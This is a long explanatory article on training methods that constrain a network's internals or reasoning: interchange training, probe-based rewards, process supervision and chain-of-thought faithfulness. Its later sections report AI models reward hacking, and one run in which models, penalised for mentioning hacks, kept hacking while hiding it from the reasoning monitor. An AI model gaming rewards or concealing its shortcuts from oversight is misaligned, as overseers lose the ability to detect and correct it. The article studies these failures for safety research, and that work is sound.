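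The plain version of the method produced no new triggers in three tasks where inoculation prompting produced many. In two of those tasks, an automated auditor searched for harmful responses and found none that the original model didn't also give, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. But the plain version kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did. Letting training turn the frozen adapter up or down for each token recovered some of the wanted trait, but brought back a few weak triggers. Results varied so much between tasks that the average advantage over older methods is uncertain, and developers have no reliable way to predict before training which method will work best.

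## Training on measurements of internal states

Routing and steering change a network's updates or activations during training without changing the objective. A developer can also include a requirement on the network's internals in the objective by adding a term that depends on the activations. This term can compare the network with a program, or it can be a probe's measurement of a property such as dishonesty.

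### Training a network to pass interchange tests

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, made a training method out of interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another. The developer writes a program C with an intermediate variable V and decides in advance which of the network's activations should hold V. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Write C(b, s) for the program's output on b when V has the value it takes on s, and N(b, s) for the network's output on b after the same swap in the chosen activations. The loss is the sum, over pairs of inputs, of

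ℓ(N(b, s), C(b, s)),

where ℓ penalises the difference between the two outputs. Developers usually combine this with the ordinary loss, which *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes as L_task + λ · L_IIT.

The program supplies the right answer for every swap, so a swapped run can serve as an ordinary training example. The gradient flows back from the output to the point of the swap and then into both runs, so the weights before that point are updated using both the base input and the source input.

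Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂":

h₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
h₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.5·x₂

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The program stores x₁ and x₂ separately and outputs true if both are true, so h₁ should hold x₁ and h₂ should hold x₂.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | true | true |
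| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | false | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | false | false |
| (0, 1), with h₁ from (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.5 | false | true |

The network is right on every ordinary input but fails six of the 32 possible swaps, including the one in the last row. One training step on that swap raised the weights 0.45 and 0.5 by about 0.05 each and slightly adjusted the output weights and the threshold. The network then passed all 32 swaps, and its answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

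If the loss is zero over all pairs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In the bracket task, a developer could use such a loss to specify that the network should compute a running height, which they could not do with the true-or-false labels.

### What interchange training has achieved

In one experiment, an image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the others the network should output. The training images left out certain digits in each of the other three positions. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right. The program labels all four digits, then uses the top-left one to select which of the others to output.

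| Training method | Test answers correct | Test swaps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from the activations | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Also training on images with swapped quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, within positions only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Making the digits readable from the activations did not help by itself. Swapping quarters of the images worked nearly as well as interchange training, so most of the improvement in the answers probably came from showing the network digits in new positions. The network in the last row passed 99.5% of swaps on its training images, so anyone who had checked only those images would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the program.

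An experiment with BERT, a pretrained language model, more clearly separates the effect on internal states from the effect on behaviour. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding new examples made the answers perfect, but the network still failed most of the interchange tests. With interchange training, scores on both the task and the interchange tests were close to 100%, as long as the developer placed the variable in the middle layers or later. The results were weaker on a third task, where a network followed written commands in a grid world. Interchange training raised accuracy on unfamiliar object sizes from 42% to 66%, but accuracy on unfamiliar directions stayed below 1%.

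*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) later used the method to teach language models about the characters inside word fragments. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used it to predict the blood glucose of people with diabetes. *CAuSE* (2025) describes it as a way to make one model mirror another's decision process as well as its outputs. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports the method and includes an example with GPT-2.

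These models are small by current standards. Recent work on large language models, such as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) and *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), uses interchange losses to train the map between the model and the variables. This helps researchers find a variable in an existing model but doesn't teach the model a new way to compute. Scale is one obstacle, and another is that the developer needs a program for the task and a sensible place to put each variable.

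### Probes as a source of reward

A developer who can't write a program may still be able to collect examples of the behaviour they want. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false factual claims) in Google's language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking such claims is expensive because it takes a capable model with web search, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited set of examples and trained probes to imitate it.

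The system works as follows:

1. One probe reads Gemma's activations as it writes and marks each span of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It must choose to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a response to match.
4. Separate probes score retractions and corrections. A good retraction identifies the mistake, while a good correction must also replace it with something true.
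5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward multiplies the probe's score by two scores from the original Gemma, one for whether the response is readable and one for whether it is on topic. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues adjusted the training to target 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training. The copy processes the text that that model has written.

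Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also extracted more useful information from Gemma than prompting it did. When Prasad and colleagues drew 256 responses to each hallucination from the original model, choosing among them by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written grades.

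### How much of the improvement is in the network

With all the probes running, and the best of 32 responses chosen for each doubtful claim, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model's own writing | 10 |
| The effect of inserted responses on the rest of the text | 35 |
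| Hallucinations that the responses resolved, on balance | 13 |

Running the trained weights without the probes would give only the first 10 points. The largest part of the improvement comes from inserting retractions and corrections into the text while the model is still writing. Prasad and colleagues suggest that reading these makes the model more cautious about what it writes next.

With the same monitoring probes and its own responses inserted, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so roughly half of the 58% reduction required no change to the weights. Training improved both the inserted responses and the model's unaided writing. But the 58% reduction comes from the model and probes together, so it is a large overestimate of how much the network itself changed.

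The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the 10-point improvement does not seem to come from saying less. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The two models also scored similarly on ten standard benchmarks, where the trained model's largest drop was two points, on MMLU. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the hallucinations, so the same mistakes could affect training and evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

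Using a frozen copy also makes this behaviour-only training, by the definition used here. The copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so two models that wrote the same text would receive the same reward, however they had produced it. The probes measure internal states, but those of the frozen copy, which serves as a reward model that takes little compute to run.

Other researchers have used similar rewards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes to grade answers against a list of criteria, and *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to decide which correct answers keep their reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write new tasks, reports that an accurate probe can still be useless for training. If the probe gives nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, the scores differ too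 little for reinforcement learning to learn from them.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output. In his view, if they also trained on the tools that examine how the model reached that output, the model would learn to defeat those tools, which developers need to detect misbehavior. Steven Byrnes quotes this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022.

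In a February 2026 essay, Neel Nanda defends research on this kind of training without claiming that leading developers should adopt it. Nanda points out that output scores are also imperfect measures of good behaviour, and thinks only experiments can show whether activations are a worse target. Some requirements are easier to state in terms of activations, such as the requirement that a model not behave well merely because it has noticed a test. Nanda also doubts that current interpretability tools are reliable enough to be the independent check that critics want to protect.

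A reply to Nanda's essay objects that a developer who trains on outputs can still examine the written reasoning and activations behind them, but one who trains on activations has nothing further back to examine. Another participant answered that "activations" covers many possible measurements, and that training on one need not make the others unreliable.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models and defends only a different design, modelled on the brain. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, beliefs and desires are stored separately and reward updates the desires, so it doesn't directly change the beliefs it depends on, though Byrnes accepts that indirect effects remain. Language models have no such division. One commenter suggested creating it with gradient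 routing, by letting rewards based on interpretability change only certain weights, but noted that such weights may not exist in a useful form.

### Direct and indirect pressure on a probe

Much of the disagreement depends on how the probe's score enters training. Write s(h) for the score a probe gives to an unwanted property, where the activations h depend on the weights w. If the developer adds λ · s(h) to the loss and backpropagates through the probe, the gradient of this term is

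λ · ∂s/∂h · ∂h/∂w.

The factor ∂s/∂h gives the direction in which moving the activations changes the score fastest. Training therefore puts direct pressure on the activations that the probe reads.

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the score from the reward instead. If the model writes answer y with probability p_w(y) and receives reward R(y), the usual update follows the average of

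R(y) · ∇ log p_w(y).

Here the score only makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose the model is equally likely to give two answers that are equally good at the task, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the rewards are −0.9 and −0.2, and their average is −0.55. The update makes the second answer more likely because its reward is above average. The update contains no information about how different activations would have changed the first answer's score.

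If the probe reads the model in training, the reward depends on the model's weights as well as the text. The exact gradient of the average reward then includes another term, the average of ∇R(y), which standard methods leave out. If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, that term is zero because the reward depends only on the text.

| How the developer uses the score | Direct pressure on the activations | Whether a change in the activations alone can change the score |
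|---|---|---|
| Backpropagates through the probe | Yes | Yes |
| Reward, with the probe on the model in training | No | Yes |
| Reward, with the probe on a frozen copy | No | No |

Both kinds of reward still put indirect pressure on the probe, since training reinforces any answers the probe scores well. Models sometimes learn to score well on a probe without changing their behaviour as intended. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the probe, the training method and the penalties used with it.

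### Updating the probe and limiting drift

That paper also tested the case that worries critics most, by backpropagating through probes for harmful or dishonest answers. The researchers gave each token t of the model's answers a probe score z_t, positive if the probe detected the unwanted property. For a single probe, they minimised

average of max(0, 1 + z_t) + β · KL.

A token with a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and a token with a score of −1 or below adds none. KL is a drift penalty, which compares the trained model's probabilities for the next token with the original model's on harmless requests. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is

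0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09.

It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and those in the harmfulness tests started without working refusals. Those trained with a frozen probe continued to give harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their original performance on three general benchmarks. Training against dishonesty also worked. One model agreed to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed and to invent evidence for it before training, but challenged the premise afterwards.

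Nanda had expected regular updates to make the method more effective, but also more likely to produce a model that probes can't read. In this experiment, newly trained probes could still detect the property about as well as in the original model. This is evidence against an absolute ban, but the new probes were trained to detect the same property as the ones used in training, so it doesn't show that other interpretability tools would still work.

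The trained models also didn't behave quite as a developer would want. They rarely refused harmful requests and often treated them as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and explained that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one. The objective specified which activations to avoid, but not what the model should do instead.

### Measures kept out of training

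Even if training against a probe works, the developer needs another way to check the result. In the Goodfire essay, McGrath proposes using some interpretability techniques for training and different ones for testing. How useful this is depends on whether the techniques make different mistakes. Suppose a training probe and an audit probe each miss 10% of dishonest answers, and training removes every dishonest answer that the training probe can detect. The audit probe will still catch 90% of the remaining dishonest answers if the probes' mistakes are independent, but if their mistakes are identical, it will catch none and the model will appear completely honest.

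Two probes with the same labels, layer and design are likely to share many mistakes, so an audit needs different data or a different method. The audit also needs to work on the trained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe for cheating on code still worked after reinforcement learning if they retrained it on the new model. Retrained probes for deception in general did much worse. A developer who had reserved only a general deception probe for the audit could therefore have been misled.

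### Whether old probes survive reinforcement learning

Bottman and Oblomkov's own experiment shows what can happen to a probe that nobody updates. They trained a small language model to determine whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a proof, but was rewarded for "underivable" only if it supplied a list that a checker accepted. When the reward for "underivable" was too low, the model learned to answer "derivable" even when this was false.

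Before the training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to detect whether the conclusion was really derivable. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped giving the honest answer. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random derivable case above a random non-derivable one, was between 0.92 and 0.99. The models therefore still represented whether the conclusion was derivable, even though their answers no longer reflected it.

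However, with its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55–98% of the underivable cases as derivable. This can happen when training shifts the scores. Suppose two underivable cases score −2 and −1, two derivable ones score 1 and 2, and the cutoff is 0. If the scores become 1, 2, 3 and 4, the underivable cases still score lower than the derivable ones, but all four are above the cutoff. In the models that stayed honest, the original cutoff was still at least 91% accurate.

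This probe was not used in the reward. For probes that are, Bottman and Oblomkov cite Fel and colleagues' November 2026 finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable as long as no gradient passes through it. Prasad and colleagues' results agree. When they moved their reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model, the probes chose successful retractions and corrections about as well as before, though this was tested in only one run.

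Other evidence suggests that the loss varies with the property and with where the probe reads it. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read the text itself transferred with little loss. At the last position before the answer, even probes trained on the finished model did worse than before in four of the six model families. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on code lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss.

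A developer who wants to keep using an old probe should therefore at least reset its cutoff, which requires labelled examples from the trained model. These are easy to produce for logic puzzles, where a program can compute the right answer, but much harder for deception, because the developer would need another way to tell which answers were deceptive.

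## Supervising written reasoning steps

A model's written reasoning lets a developer specify some intermediate steps without a probe or any other access to activations.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written "3 × 4 = 12", later tokens can depend on the 12. A written step is therefore an output that can also serve as an intermediate value in a longer computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues' proposal to think of written reasoning as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to the reader.

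Rewarding the steps is still behaviour-only training, although it also specifies how the model should reach the answer. But the model can write a step and then not use it, because later tokens can also draw on the question and on the activations at earlier positions.

### Credit when two errors cancel

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result only, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Suppose a customer buys three tickets at £4 each and a £5 programme, and pays with a £20 note. The right change is £3. A model reaches that answer by making two mistakes that cancel:

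| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 13 | correct | incorrect |
| 13 + 5 = 17 | correct | incorrect |
| 20 − 17 = 3 | correct | incorrect |

The outcome label is the same for every step because it records only whether the final answer is right. The process label records whether all the steps so far are right, so even the valid subtraction in the last line counts as incorrect. Reinforcement learning would make both false sums more likely if it used outcome labels, but would make the first one less likely if it used process labels.

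Developers usually train a reward model to predict these labels, so that nobody has to check every new solution. For a problem q and a solution x with steps x₁, x₂ and so on, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two kinds as

p = ORM(q, x) and p_t = PRM([q, x₁, …, x_{t−1}], x_t).

The outcome reward model (ORM) estimates the probability that the final answer is right, and the process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that step t is right.

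### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They gave one version of the model five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained another version on solutions written by people.

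The researchers counted wrong final answers on the test set. They also took 200 problems that each model had answered correctly and asked people to look for mistakes in the steps. For every problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or an outcome reward model chose among them:

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
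| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers alone led to many more faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. One such solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty steps are noisy. In the first row, the figure is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

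The outcome reward model predicted the correctness of steps better than its training would suggest. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used such a reward model for reinforcement learning instead of checking the answer directly, the rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be peculiar to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, by contrast, might score well by manipulating people.

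Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a larger comparison at OpenAI with reward models based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Labellers stopped at the first mistake, so in the ticket example they would label only the first line. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68.

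The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues also ran a test on 234 questions from exams released after GPT-4's pretraining data was collected, with 100 solutions per question. The PRM's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. The researchers therefore used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Process supervision still did better at every dataset size. The researchers had a stronger base model, many more labels and harder problems than Uesato and colleagues, and any of these might explain why process supervision now improved final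 answers too. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about selecting good solutions and does not show that step labels change how a model reasons.

### How developers train reasoning models

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers automated it. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used eight continuations per step in its version. Because these labels depend on final answers, they reintroduce outcome supervision, and a false step can score well. If six of eight continuations from "3 × 4 = 13" still reach the right answer, £3, that step scores 75%.

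DeepSeek dropped step labels for its reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek used no neural reward models, outcome or step, on reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit their flaws during large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether a step is right, and laborious to keep retraining the reward model.

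The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek also rewarded the full version of R1 for keeping to one language, since R1-Zero had mixed several. DeepSeek thus supervised the layout and language of the reasoning, but not the correctness of each step.

R1 is nearly two years old, and some developers may now use a different recipe. Researchers are still studying step-level supervision. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models make learning more efficient, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with checks that a program can run, and cites work by Kamoi and colleagues that uses formal verification tools to train step judges. These approaches suit steps with a definite right answer. An agent's next action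 often has no definite right answer, so developers have to estimate its value from what happens later.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Suppose a developer trains a model on the bracket task and rewards it for writing the height after each symbol before it answers. A program can check every height, but this doesn't ensure that the model follows the running-height procedure. On the training strings, the model can get the right answer by using only the last height, which amounts to Equal-Count. Given `())(`, a model that does this would correctly write 1, 0, −1, 0 and then wrongly accept the string.

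The developer could catch this by editing the text. If the developer replaces the 2 in the heights for `(())` with −1, a model that uses all the heights should reject the string, and one that reads only the last height should still accept it. This is much like an interchange intervention, except that the developer changes a value in the written text.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind on thousands of problems. They took solutions that a model had got right, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They then counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, the results were:

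| Task | Accuracy before editing | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer even when a reasoning step was edited to contain an error. On hard ones, its answer depended much more on the written steps. Difficulty seems to matter more than the type of error. The type could have explained the difference, because the edits changed numbers in the maths problems and used false statements in the other problems, but changing numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

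The size of the gap is less certain. People who checked a random sample put the rate for hard reasoning at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That was still above the 15% they found for knowledge questions and zero for school maths. Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often than the others, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work.

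Other tests have had similar results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that, across 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time, though some of those steps may have repeated information found elsewhere in the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

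A plausible reason is that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive operations it can perform before it writes the next token. It can work out 3 × 4 within that limit, but a long calculation may not fit, in which case the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back. The length of calculation that fits probably grows as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at working without written steps.

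These tests measure whether the text affects the answer. Faithfulness usually also requires that the text describe the computation that produced the answer. A model might ignore an edited step because it had worked out the answer internally, using the same method it wrote down. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes right answers after wrong steps as a sign that the model may have used steps it didn't write. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of the reasoning might happen in the activations.

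A common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that uses the hint says so. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) studied this question in reasoning models, and Jia and Mu cite a finding that such models mention their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it used only one kind of hint.

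### A penalty on what the reasoning mentions

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

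During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

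If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number the model never mentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so much of the 61% drop may have come from the model writing less about each hack.

A simple set of rewards shows why training would have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a successful hack earns 1, and the grader takes off 0.5 if it reads about the hack:

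| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hacks and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, a model earns more reward for behaving honestly than for taking a shortcut and writing about it, but it earns the most for taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The developer wanted to stop the model from taking the shortcut, but the grader only penalizes writing about it.

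Specifying a reasoning step by its appearance works when the developer cares about the appearance itself, as with DeepSeek's rewards for layout and language. It can also work for arithmetic, because "3 × 4 = 13" is false whatever the model was doing internally. It fails when the text is only evidence of some other behaviour and the model can remove that evidence without changing the behaviour.

Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why. Critics of training on interpretability tools make the same argument about activations. The policy rules out some forms of process supervision, but developers can still penalise a hack that they find in the finished work. The policy also does not guarantee that the reasoning is candid. At the beginning of training, the model in Google's run already failed to mention 11.2% of its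 hacks, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports other models that learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem.
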